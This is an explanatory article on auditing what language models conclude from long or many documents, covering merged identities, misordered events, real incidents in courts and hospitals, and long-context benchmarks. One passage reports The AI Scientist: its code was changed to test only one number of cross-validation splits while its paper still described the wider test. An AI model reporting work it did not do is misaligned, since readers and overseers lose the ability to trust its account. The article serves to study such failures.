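# Auditing what language models conclude from long and multiple documents

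## What does it take to audit a conclusion drawn from many documents?

Auditing a language model's conclusion means tracing it back to the documents the model read and checking whether they support it. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Current models can take in a whole court file or hospital chart in a single request and return a one-page summary. The person who relies on that summary often hasn't read the file, so the audit has to start from the summary and work back to the sources. The auditor can be any person or program that did not write the conclusion.

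Looking up the sources quickly exposes some errors, such as a court judgment that the model invented. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 suspected or confirmed British cases of this problem by October. Looking up sources helps much less when the documents are real and contain the facts cited, but the summary combines those facts incorrectly.

### How a model takes in a file

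Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A short common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take three or four. The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest current models, has a context window of one million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a rule of thumb of about 500 pages per 200,000 tokens, so a million tokens is roughly 2,500 pages. The documents can't fill all of that space, because instructions, earlier conversation, tool output and the model's own writing count towards the same limit.

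Inside the window, a mechanism called attention connects one part of the text to another. For each token, the model computes weights over that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to one, and the model blends information from those tokens in those proportions, then repeats this through many layers. Attention lets the model connect the words "duty engineer" on page 300 to a name on page 2. The output doesn't show whether the model connected them to the right name, and the weights are a vast set of numbers that nobody can read as a list of sources.

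Many systems use retrieval, which means finding the relevant passages in the input or a document store before the model reasons over them. Typically a program scores each passage for similarity to the question and gives the model the few that score highest. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a search for evidence of a treatment reducing a symptom returns papers that mention both, whether they confirm the effect, refute it or study something else. Because the passages are chosen for their topic, the model still has to work out what each one proves.

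Before answering, a model may write out its reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model generates this text just as it generates the answer, and it can draw on the text through attention when it writes the answer. The chain of thought looks like an explanation, but it may omit some of what shaped the answer.

An agent is a model running in a loop: it searches, opens documents, takes notes and picks the next step. On a long job, the context window fills up and the system compresses earlier material into a summary, so the agent works from notes instead of the documents. Rasheed and colleagues observe that such summaries help the agent continue without repeating searches, but do not preserve which evidence supports which claim. Their example is The AI Scientist, an automated research system built by the company Sakana. Its plan called for cross-validation, which tests a model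 on different splits of the data, with several different numbers of splits. Later revisions of the code in effect tested only one number of splits, but the finished paper still described the wider test, so comparing the paper with the plan would not have revealed the change.

### The duty engineer

Take an invented case from a pumping station where a valve has failed. The file holds five documents:

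1. A roster has Okafor as duty engineer to 4 March and Lindt from 5 March.
2. In the log of 2 March, an entry reads: duty engineer postponed valve inspection.
3. In the alarm log of 6 March, an entry reads: duty engineer acknowledged pressure alarm.
4. According to a report of 9 March, the valve failed yesterday, and the inspection postponed the week before would have shown the corrosion.
5. According to an interview note of 12 March, the duty engineer had not known of the postponement.

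A manager asks a model what part the duty engineer played in these events. The model answers in one sentence that the duty engineer postponed the inspection, acknowledged the alarm and later denied knowing of the postponement. Each clause matches a source almost word for word, but the sentence is false because it merges two people. Okafor was the duty engineer on 2 March and Lindt on 6 and 12 March, so nobody in the file did all three things. Someone could lose their job over this mistake, because it makes the duty engineer look like a liar, when Lindt had taken over without knowing that an inspection was outstanding.

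Linking each clause of the summary to its source would not have exposed the error. A manager who followed the links would find that the log entry, the alarm entry and the interview note all match the summary. To find the error, the manager would have to check the roster, which no clause of the summary needs to quote. An auditor therefore needs an evidence trail, which consists of the passages that together justify a conclusion and the relations between them that make them do so.

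Real models have produced the same error. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share, retrieved five short passages for each name, and had models write a biography from those passages alone. The open model Llama-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with the death year of a man from American football. The prompt included the page titles, which on Wikipedia often include a label in brackets to tell namesakes apart.

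Chiang and Lee then scored the biography with FActScore, a standard measure that splits a text into single facts and calculates the share that the reference source supports. It scored 100%. Their own version, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that an uninformed reader would take to be about one person. It then finds the Wikipedia entry that best fits the group and counts only the facts that entry supports. On a biography of John Hemming that blended three men, the score fell from 100% to 71%. For the two open models whose biographies human annotators checked, D-FActScore was 8% to 16% lower than the ordinary score. Those models date from 2023, so the figures are out of date, but the ordinary score still has the same flaw, because any check that takes facts one at a time will miss an error in how they are combined.

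In the pumping-station file the auditor has three such relations to recover: identity, order and cause.

Identity is the matter of who "the duty engineer" is in each entry. Linguists speak of coreference when different expressions, such as a name, a title and a pronoun, point to the same person. The trap in this file is the reverse, one expression that points to two people. Even the correct reading rests on an assumption. The interview note gives no name, and Lindt is the obvious candidate only if the title means whoever held the post at the time. (Okafor would hardly have been unaware of Okafor's own decision, which helps.)

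The order of events has to be worked out from both dates and wording. The report of 9 March mentions the failure before the postponement, although the postponement happened first. "Yesterday" means 8 March when counted from the report's date, but counting from the interview note would put the failure on 11 March. The order of events can also affect which person a log entry refers to. If a wrong date places an entry on the wrong side of the handover, the entry will be attributed to the wrong engineer.

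The file's evidence is weakest on cause. The report supports the claim that the inspection would have shown the corrosion had it gone ahead. To conclude that the postponement caused the failure, one also needs to know that somebody would have acted on the finding before 8 March, and none of the five documents establishes that. The entry for the alarm two days before the failure does not show that Lindt ignored a warning, though a reader will easily infer that. The entry does not connect the alarm to the valve, and an engineer who acknowledges an alarm may well go on to deal with it.

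### Four questions about one conclusion

Someone who asks whether a model's conclusion is right may be asking whether it is true, whether the sources support it, whether the model drew it from those sources, or whether someone could later reconstruct how the model reached it. A good result on one of these questions is weak evidence about the others.

A conclusion can be well supported by the file and still be false, because the file itself may be wrong. Suppose Okafor had swapped shifts with a colleague on 2 March and nobody amended the roster. The file would then strongly support the statement that Okafor postponed the inspection, even though the statement was false. An auditor who had only the file could not discover the error.

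A claim is supported if it is stated in or implied by the cited passage, or by the cited passages taken together. If a model names Okafor and cites only the log of 2 March, the citation fails because the log entry contains no name. The log and the roster together do support the claim. Most scores for citation quality measure this kind of support. Chiang and Lee show that one of them, citation recall, fails in the same way as FActScore to detect when a text merges different people into one.

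An explanation is faithful if the sources or reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. Suppose a model outputs "Okafor" because that is the first name on the roster, then cites the log and the roster. The answer is true and the citations fully support it, but the model didn't use the dates on the roster. Asked who acknowledged the alarm, it would output "Okafor" again, this time wrongly. Reading the citations would not reveal this habit, but an auditor might detect it by reversing the two lines of the roster, leaving the dates unchanged, and running the question again. The answer will stay the same if it came from the dates and switch to Lindt if it came from position.

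Reconstruction means that an investigator can establish, months later, which documents the model received, which passages the retrieval step selected, what the intermediate notes contained and which draft a person approved. Logging duties in some AI laws aim at this. Rasheed and colleagues, whose paper is an argument for a standard and not a measurement, say the usual logs fall short because they record an agent's queries, the papers it retrieved and the code it ran, but not how it got from the evidence to its claim. Running the job again does not recover that step, because the model may make different choices the second time.

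According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), Bodanki and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patient charts, across seven hospitals. Among 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, only 37.9% matched in meaning. The tool also drew on an average of 5.8% of the notes available. This may be enough for a short summary, since notes in a long chart often repeat each other. But to audit a summary, a doctor has to know which notes it came from, and a second run may give a different account.

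### Who needs such audits

Auditing is most needed where people act on a file they have not fully read and must answer for the result, as in courts. On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The state's lawyers objected to its contents. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, referred to four people who do not appear in the case, misquoted the state law and made factual statements that the record does not support.

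Wingate (2025) explained in a letter that October that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to synthesise public information on the docket, the court's running file of the case. An early draft was then docketed without the usual review. He attributed the errors to "a lapse in human oversight". He did not explain whether the tool had pulled in people from another case or made them up, and an auditor would want to know because these are different kinds of error. The opposing lawyers could catch the errors without an audit trail, since they knew who their opponents were. Later readers would find it harder, because Wingate removed the faulty order from the public docket, although a copy survives as an exhibit to a motion.

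His chambers now have a second clerk review every draft, and they attach a printout of every cited case. The printouts should stop invented or misquoted precedents, but they won't reveal a wrong party or an unsupported statement of fact. A reviewer can find those errors only by checking the record of the case being decided.

In medicine, the errors most like the duty engineer's are about when something happened. Emergency physicians open their notes with a "one-liner", a sentence summarizing the patient's history and present complaint. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, now an old OpenAI model, on writing these sentences from the notes of each patient's last hospital stay. The notes averaged about 5,600 words per patient, and the model chose which of them to use. When given only instructions,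 it repeatedly presented chronic conditions as new complaints, which the researchers call timeline collapse, and old test results as findings from the current visit, which they call result misattribution. The conditions and results were in the chart, but a doctor who mistakes last year's normal scan for today's may send a sick patient home.

Golchini and colleagues then added worked examples to each patient's prompt, using the three most similar past cases and the sentence a physician had written for each. The errors fell substantially but did not stop; the researchers give no rate for either. Twenty-one emergency physicians then compared the model's sentences with those of the treating doctors for 99 visits, without knowing which was which. They rated the model higher on accuracy, at 4.18 against 3.40 out of 5. Part of that gap arises because the reviewers judged both sentences against the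 notes the model had worked from, so anything a doctor had learned at the bedside could look unsupported. The researchers treat their figures as likely upper bounds. The doctors' sentences could also be wrong. One reviewer noted that both versions listed a blood clot in the brain that doctors had suspected at first but the final scan did not show.

The researchers recommend that such tools cite the excerpt behind each statement, and that prompts tie each note to its date. The dates seem more important, because a link to an old scan still leads to a genuine scan, and the doctor will spot the error only by noticing the scan's date.

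Few hospitals could have people reread the charts to check these summaries. Idem Labs, a company that argues for outside evaluation, reports in *Activated, Not Audited* (2026) that Epic's chart summaries are used more than 16 million times a month. In the seven-hospital study, Bodanki and colleagues used an automatic detector, which flagged 11.79% of about 40,000 statements as hallucinated. They had validated the detector against physicians' judgements on five summaries, a small sample for so precise a rate.

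Even a crude record of where a conclusion came from can help. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a London patient who did not have diabetes was invited to a diabetic eye screening. He requested his full records and found the diagnosis in an entry labelled "generated by Annie AI". The entry's content was invented rather than merged from real facts, and it even included a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". But the label let a layman find the source of the error. According to a health service representative, a member of staff had noticed the mistake but then saved the original version instead of the corrected one. Wingate's chambers made much the same mistake. Both had a review that was supposed to catch errors, but the wrong draft bypassed it.

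Designers sometimes deliberately leave out the references that would let a reader trace a summary's statements to their source. In 2024 the British government piloted a tool that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the summaries gave no references to the transcript because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Specialists read every summary before use and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers with the tool got through transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, but some said they had saved little time because they could not see where in the transcript a statement came from. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, stated that decision-makers must still read all the evidence in a claim. Doing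 so lets them catch a merged identity or a misplaced date without references, but it reduces the time saved. If they are short of time and rely on the summary instead, they may have to search 50 pages to find the source of a single statement.

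## How well do current models reason over scattered evidence?

Developers have long used needle-in-a-haystack tests to check a model's reading. They insert an unrelated sentence into a long text, such as "The key to locker 12 is under the blue mat," and ask the model where the key is. A correct answer shows that the model can find one sentence among thousands, but it is only weak evidence of how the model would handle the pumping-station file. The planted sentence often differs from its surroundings in topic and style, and the question repeats its words. The planted sentence also contains the whole answer, whereas no single document in the pumping-station file identifies who postponed the inspection.

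Harder tests spread the evidence over several places. In 2025, Mai and Attia's *HELM Long Context* tested ten models on five tasks, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. In one task, the tester mixes the passages needed to answer a question with unrelated ones. In another, the tester hides several identical requests in a long conversation, such as requests for a poem about tapirs, and the model must reproduce the second poem. In both tasks, the tester still chooses and places the evidence. Questions about real novels avoid that problem, but a model may already know the book from its training, so the two novel-based tasks replace the main characters' names.

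Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, built its Long Context Reasoning test, AA-LCR, from 234 real documents such as company reports and legal texts. Each of the 100 questions comes with a set of documents averaging about 100,000 tokens, and the answer has to be inferred from several of them (Artificial Analysis, 2025). OpenAI's o3 led in August 2025 with 69%, though that score is now out of date. People given the same documents typically answered only 40–60% of the questions correctly on their first attempt, but largely agreed with the right answers once they saw them. Checking a conclusion may therefore be easier than reaching it, although some of the testers may have deferred to the answer they were shown.

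AA-LCR groups its questions by document type, so an auditor can't tell from a score whether a model is worse at reasoning about identity, order or cause. A newer test groups its questions by how the pieces of evidence are related.

### Finding the trail before writing the question

Makers of multi-step tests often pick an answer first and then assemble passages that lead to it, but a model can sometimes answer the resulting question from one passage alone. For *WILDTRACE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead searched 214 public texts for evidence trails that were already there. The texts were a mixture of incident reports, lesser-known English fiction and Chinese literature.

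A program first cut each text into overlapping windows of about 25,000 characters. A language model listed the people, events, dates, quotations and local relations in each window and recorded their positions in the text. The researchers then used rules and the model to generate possible links between the entries, such as two names belonging to one person or one event causing another. They kept a link only if the surrounding text stated or implied it. If a link rested on an ambiguous pronoun or a shared theme, they rejected it or sent it to a human reviewer.

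The researchers searched the network of links for particular patterns, such as several causes leading to one outcome. They wrote the question, a reference answer and a rubric only after finding a trail. The rubric awards points for each required fact or relation.

This procedure produced 3,506 candidate questions, of which 481 survived the checks. The researchers first asked models the questions without the document. This removed 38% of the candidates, because a model that can answer from memory or by guessing isn't reasoning over the text. They also ran leave-one-out checks, removing one passage at a time and testing whether the rest still determined the answer. If a single passage was enough, they rejected or repaired the question. Strong readers also had to be able to answer each question when given the hidden passages.

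In the pumping-station file, the leave-one-out check shows that an auditor needs both the log of 2 March and the roster to establish who postponed the inspection. The log gives the date to look up in the roster, which gives the name. Removing the alarm log changes nothing, so it isn't needed. The check identifies which documents the question requires, but a particular model may still have reached its answer from something else.

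Chen and colleagues distinguish seven relations. For each, the table gives an invented example question about the pumping station and the average score of the 18 systems they tested.

| Relation | What the answer requires | Example | Tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | Finding the one thing that meets several scattered conditions | Who was on duty on 6 March and had not known of the postponement? | 71 | 70% |
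| Comparison | Setting two cases side by side on the same point | How did the two engineers' roles differ? | 67 | 61% |
| Forward chain | Using the result of one step in the next | Who postponed the inspection? | 73 | 53–54% |
| Temporal reconstruction | Recovering the order of events when the text tells them in another order | Which came first, the alarm or the failure? | 71 | 53–54% |
| Causal attribution | Combining the factors that led to an outcome | What contributed to the failure? | 67 | 53–54% |
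| Abductive inference | Finding the unstated explanation that fits the observations | Why did Lindt not arrange a new inspection? | 65 | 53–54% |
| Counterfactual branch | Following what would have happened otherwise, without mixing it with what did | What would have followed if the inspection had gone ahead? | 67 | 49% |

Each system received the complete document and the question, with no hint about which passages mattered. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 75.3%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 72.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 71.0%. The margins of error of the top five overlap, so their exact order is uncertain.

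These scores are the average share of rubric points earned. A model could score 75% by earning three-quarters of the points on every question, without answering any of them completely. A score of 75.3% therefore doesn't mean that a model's conclusion has a three-in-four chance of being right.

The variation across types of relation is more useful to an auditor. In an intersection question, every condition describes the same person or event, so a model that overlooks one condition may still find the right answer. In questions about order and cause, a mistake is more likely to produce a wrong answer, because the model has to track the direction of each relation as well as the facts. A counterfactual question adds a second version of events, and the model must find where the two versions diverge and change only what follows from that point.

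Some of the gap may also come from how the answers were graded. An answer to an intersection question can meet much of the rubric by naming the right person, while an answer about an alternative course of events has more parts to get wrong. Even so, an auditor with limited time would do well to check claims about order and cause before claims about who meets a list of conditions.

### Two scandals merged into one

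One task shows how a model can find relevant passages but miss how they are related. In a work of fiction of roughly 950,000 tokens, two innocent people look guilty because letters or documents are missing, and the model must compare their cases to answer the question.

Jack Tanerton sails on the *Rose of Delhi*. The Rector has written a letter forbidding the voyage, but Aunt Dean burns it, along with Jack's farewell letter. Jack never receives the Rector's refusal, but everyone concludes that he defied it, and he is nearly disinherited. Much later in the book, Mamie Lee comes home with a child and no proof of marriage. Her husband, James West, eventually returns with a marriage certificate from Bristol. She had not heard from him because he had been wounded in battle and his letters had gone to Ireland.

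The passages about Jack appear roughly 9% of the way through the text, and those about Mamie roughly 80%, more than 650,000 tokens later. A full answer has to explain that somebody deliberately created the false impression of Jack, while Mamie suffered because proof was missing and contact failed.

Gemini 3.1 Pro drew this contrast and earned 96.7% of the credit. GPT-5.1 recovered parts of Jack's story but missed the reversal in Mamie's, and earned 45.7%. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus merged the burnt letters, the marriage certificate and the misdirected letters into one general misunderstanding, and earned 36.7%.

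Like the summary of the duty engineer, the answer from Qwen3.7-Plus combines real facts wrongly. It still earned more than a third of the points, which is another reason not to read the overall scores as rates of correct conclusions.

MiniMax-M2.7 scored zero on this task because the book was too long for its context window. The researchers never sent it the text, and they counted all such cases as zero. Only 210 of the 481 tasks have sources that fit within 256,000 tokens, so a model with a window of that size could score at most 44% overall. MiniMax-M2.7's last place, at 28.9%, therefore reflects its window as well as its reasoning.

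The zeros also pull down the averages in the table. The mean across all 18 systems is about 56%, compared with 75.3% for the best system. The table is therefore a better guide to which relations are hard than to how often the best model fails at each. Most systems scored highest on the shortest sources and lower on the longest, even when the text fit in the context window.

The judges could also easily miss an invented detail that the rubric didn't cover, and such a detail could badly mislead a reader. All three judges were language models, and they saw the question, the rubric and the answer, but not the source. The researchers had checked the rubrics against the sources beforehand, so the judges could tell whether an answer contained the required points, but they couldn't check anything else in it. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of them was among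 the models tested, but each belongs to the same family as a model that was.

The test is also simpler than the auditor's problem because each question involves one main relation, whereas the manager's question about the duty engineer involves several. Chen and colleagues didn't test systems that retrieve passages or reread the text in several rounds, which might do better or worse than a model that reads everything at once.

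### From one document to a company's files

Every WILDTRACE task concerns a single document, but an investigator may have to examine a whole archive. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *CorpusQA* that most existing tests assume that a few passages contain the answer. For some questions, no such passages exist. For example, to find out which of its sites postponed the most inspections last year, the pumping station's owner would have to go through every site's logs, and missing a few entries could change the result. CorpusQA extends to 10 million tokens, ten times the context window of Claude Fable 5.2.

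Real company archives make poor test material, because firms don't want to share them and nobody has a complete list of correct answers. *CorporateBench* (Hamilton, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore simulates four firms. The smallest has 12 employees and 353 documents, and the largest has 10,210 employees and 232,692 documents. For each firm, a program created departments, teams and projects, then simulated meetings, tasks and changes in the hierarchy over 90 days. It recorded these in a database and generated matching emails, agendas, minutes and calendar entries. Because the database holds the firm's true state at every point, the researchers could compute the correct answers to their 3,000 questions.

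A model answers either by retrieving documents or by querying the database directly, with at most five tool calls per question. With the database, the model doesn't have to find or read any documents, so the difference between the two results gives an idea of how much goes wrong in finding and reading the evidence rather than in working out what the question requires.

The size of the archive matters most when the model has to retrieve documents. Each call returns ten documents, so five calls return at most 50, which is 14% of the smallest firm's archive but only 0.02% of the largest firm's. If the search works well, 50 documents are plenty for a question about one meeting, but they can't be enough for a count across the whole company unless some document already contains the total. A model that reasons better would face the same limit, because it wouldn't see the missing documents either.

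Simulated archives share some of the artificiality of planted facts. Hamilton and colleagues generated the documents around pieces of text derived from the database, and modelled the structure of the emails on real ones from the energy company Enron. A generated email may still state its facts more plainly than a real one, in which a colleague might write "let's push it back, as discussed". Good results on a simulated archive could therefore overstate how well a model would do on a real one.

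*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also reports, from tests on other simulated archives, that models were much worse at combining facts across documents than at extracting them from one. Models that were good at finding real facts could still make up others, so a low rate of missed evidence doesn't guarantee a low rate of invented facts.

Newer models still have difficulty reasoning over scattered evidence. *SynthCorp* (November 2026) describes a platform that simulates business events and the changes they cause in a firm's tables and policy documents. Many of its tasks are now easy for the strongest models, but leading agents still fail some that combine several events. The simulation logs every change, so the researchers can verify the reference answers.

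### The models of late 2026

The systems in WILDTRACE are older than today's best models, which include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The closest comparison between the two generations comes from GraphWalks, an artificial test developed by OpenAI. It fills the context window with a list of one-way links between arbitrary labels. In the "parents" version, the model must name every label that links directly to a given one. In the harder version, breadth-first search (BFS), the model starts from one label and must follow the links for a set number of steps. The F1 score falls when the model omits correct labels or includes wrong ones.

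Agentpedia, a site that covers AI tools, gives results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and the related Claude Mythos 5. With a million tokens of links, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the parents task and 79.4 on the breadth-first search (BFS) task. Its BFS score was higher, at 91.1, with 256,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.8, which came second in WILDTRACE, scored 83.3 on parents and 68.1 on BFS with a million tokens.

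Direct lookup is therefore close to solved even in a full context window, but following a chain through the same amount of text is not. Opus 4.8 trailed by 11 points on the long BFS test, so current models would probably also beat the WILDTRACE scores. The margin is hard to predict because every link in GraphWalks is explicit, whereas a model reading an accident report has to infer that one event led to another.

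The published tests for the newest models look more like office work. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* includes no test devoted to long documents. The closest is AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis (2026) added to its main index in September. Industry experts built its tasks around projects that each have thousands of source files and would take people several weeks. Fable 5.2 scored 66.1% on the rubrics, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 61.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 61.2%, and GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, 52.0%.

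AA-Briefcase measures the quality of finished work, so a model may lose points for weak analysis rather than for misreading a file. Its second score comes from comparing the models' work in pairs. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon have almost the same rubric score, but in the paired ranking Opus 5.5 has 1,800 points and Gemini 4 Carbon has 1,611. On the usual scale for such rankings, that gap means Opus 5.5 would win about three comparisons in four. A reader may therefore prefer one report to another even if it doesn't meet more of the requirements.

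Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the company's older test, AA-LCR, as a legacy evaluation. The version of the company's index in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, which covers a model released in September, still included AA-LCR, but the version in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* does not. The current index instead includes GDP.pdf, Surge AI's test of reasoning over 4,592 pages of PDF documents.

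A benchmark is saturated when new models no longer improve much on it, which can happen well below a perfect score. Vals AI, another testing company, has stopped running new models on its test of long credit agreements because its scores have saturated. According to Vals AI's *CorpFin*, the top three models in August were within two points of one another, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.19%. Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the questions or the answer key, but unless most do, a lender relying on that model would still get a wrong answer to about one such question in four.

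## Why does longer input weaken reasoning even when the evidence is found?

A model that answers wrongly about a long file may have missed the evidence, or it may have found and quoted the right passage but still drawn the wrong conclusion. A better search will not fix the second problem. Experiments suggest four causes: the length of the input itself, the position of the evidence in it, other text that resembles the evidence, and the model's tendency to reason more briefly when the input contains irrelevant material. All four usually occur together with real files, so researchers have built artificial inputs to separate them.

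### Length

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short problems that models usually solve, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They put the facts at the start of the input, the question at the end and up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure.

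Meta's small open model Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens with essays as filler, about as many as it did without filler. Its accuracy in answering those problems still fell by 24.2%.

The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. One problem stated that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. The model correctly answered 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it worked out that x2 was 100, but then wrote that it could not find x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

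Next the researchers blocked the model's attention to the filler, so that it could use only the words of the short version. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of fifty still fell from 97% to 47%, and on school mathematics it fell from 86.1% to 66.5%. The filler could not have distracted the model, but the facts were still 30,000 positions away from the question. In another test, the researchers therefore put the spaces first and the facts right before the question. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral-7B, another small open model. The models could attend to the spaces in that test, so neither experiment rules out both distraction and distance, but together they make it hard to blame either one alone. Du and colleagues link the effect to training, which leaves models better at some positions than others.

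They also tried a remedy in which the model first recited the relevant facts, then solved the problem in a fresh session with only the recitation and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the input, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. The remedy works only if the recitation includes everything needed to answer the question. In the pumping-station file, a model could easily leave out the roster, because it looks irrelevant until one notices that the duty engineer changed.

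### Position

In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that models answering questions from several documents used information at the beginning or end of the input better than information in the middle. The usual explanation is that attention weights depend on a passage's position as well as its relevance. Recent text tends to get high weights because the words most useful for predicting the next one are usually close by. The opening also has an advantage, because every later token can attend to it and it can influence the text in between. A passage in the middle has neither advantage, and because the weights add up to one, its share tends to shrink as the input grows. A passage that closely matches the question can still get a high weight, which is why models pass needle-in-a-haystack tests, but one whose relevance is less obvious may get too little to affect the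 answer.

In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models solve a school mathematics problem placed in the middle or at the end of an input of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. The filler was other mathematics problems with worked solutions, similar problems without solutions, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news. When the input was 64,000 tokens long and the filler included worked solutions, Qwen 2.5-7B, a small older model from Alibaba, solved 94% of the test problems at the end and none in the middle. Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% at the end and 8% in the middle.

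Those drops depend on the surrounding text as well as on position. When the filler was unrelated prose, MiMo-v2-Flash did as well with the problem in the middle as at the end. Across the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers matched the answer to one of the filler problems when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. The middle position seems to do most harm when the surrounding text contains a competing answer. When the researchers left the problem in the middle and added a copy at the end, all nine models came within four points of their usual end-position accuracy at 8,000 tokens, so they could still solve it.

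The experiment moved the whole problem, including its question. A manager who asks about a file usually puts the question at the end, with only the evidence in the middle, so the 94-point drop probably overstates the danger. Each condition also had only 50 problems, so each score has a margin of error of up to 14 points. Still, an auditor can run a simple version of the test by shuffling the documents and asking again. If five documents are dated, their upload order should not change the model's answer about who postponed the inspection.

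### Text that resembles the evidence

Company archives contain many near-duplicates, such as last year's accounts and earlier drafts of a contract. Unrelated essays are a poor substitute for these, because a model can recognise the essays as padding and ignore them.

In *Logic Haystacks* (Sileo, 2025), the model gets a numbered list of simple statements and a claim, and must name the statements that together contradict the claim. For example, "Everyone who is happy is rich" and "Mary is happy" contradict "Mary is not rich". The other statements draw on the same set of names and traits, so none of them looks like padding. Sileo confirmed that each problem had exactly one right answer by running leave-one-out checks, like those in WILDTRACE, with a theorem prover (a program that checks what follows logically from a set of statements).

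Scores began to fall sharply at 128 statements (about 1,600 tokens), although the same models passed needle-in-a-haystack tests almost perfectly at 32,000 tokens. When the contradiction depended on two statements, no model scored above 20% on a list of 1,024. The statements models wrongly picked tended to share words with the claim. The models were from 2024 and had to answer without explanation, so current models would probably do much better. The gap between the two kinds of filler is the more lasting result, because it means that a test padded with essays overstates how much text a model can handle.

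The distractors in Sileo's test kept models from finding the evidence, but distractors can also mislead a model that has been given the right document. Sugue (2026) reports in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* on an experiment by Ben Faircloth of the AI company Seekr, which used 80 questions about the US Treasury's financial statements. Given only the correct statement, the open model Llama-3.3-70B answered 95% of the questions correctly, and Qwen2.5-72B answered 92.5%. When Faircloth added statements from other years, accuracy fell to 85% for Llama and 87.5% for Qwen.

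That is a net loss of eight questions for one model and four for the other, too few for the exact rates to be reliable. Search caused far more errors. When the system had to pick from all the statements itself, accuracy on the questions it answered fell to 37.1% and 30.4%, mostly because it retrieved the wrong record. An auditor could spot a wrong record in the retrieval log, but the log would look normal if the model had the right statement and took its figure from the one beside it.

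The same mistake can happen within a single document. *Show Your Work* (2026) tested ten small open models on company filings and classified their 944 confident wrong answers. In 57% of these, the model gave the right digits but the wrong scale or unit, and in 30% it took a figure from the wrong period or column of the right line. An automatic checker that looks for the quoted line in the filing passes both kinds of error, because the line is genuine and contains the digits. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026), another test on financial documents, reports similar errors from manual inspection, where the model found the right company but the wrong period, or the right table but the wrong row. An auditor who follows a citation to a number should therefore also check the column heading and units.

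### Shorter reasoning

Irrelevant text can also make a model reason less about a problem. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave models hard mathematics and science problems alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, after an unrelated exchange in the same conversation, or together with a second problem. The models usually wrote much less reasoning when the problem was not alone, up to 74% less in one of the conversation tests. On the science questions, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote about two-thirds less after the Shakespeare passage, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

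The traces that the researchers read from one model showed no sign of confusion. The model wrote briefly that the plays were irrelevant and moved on. Its checking shrank the most. With the plays in the input, the model reached its first candidate answer only 12.4% sooner, but its reasoning after that point was 36.1% shorter.

The model might have had less to check because it reached the answer by an easier route, so the researchers held the reasoning constant. They cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the model continue from there, with or without irrelevant text at the start of the input. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without the irrelevant text and in 46% of cases with 16,000 tokens of it. With the added text, the model also less often used words that tend to introduce a second look, such as "wait" and "alternatively".

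The irrelevant text also raised the model's stated confidence. When the model rated reasoning it had produced without any added text, it gave its highest rating in 62% of cases. With 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text in front of the same reasoning, that share rose to 90.4%. A model's stated confidence may therefore be a poor guide to which conclusions from a long file need checking.

A prompt that demanded maximum effort made gpt-oss-120b write more, but placing Shakespeare's plays before the mathematics problems still shortened its output by 51%, the same reduction as without that prompt. Inserting "Wait, let's check everything again" raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 4 31B on the mathematics problems from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the input, and to 71.8% when the researchers removed the plays before the check. A second check is therefore likely to work better in a fresh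 session that contains only the relevant passages, though someone has to choose those passages correctly.

### A risk that no longer affects the judgment

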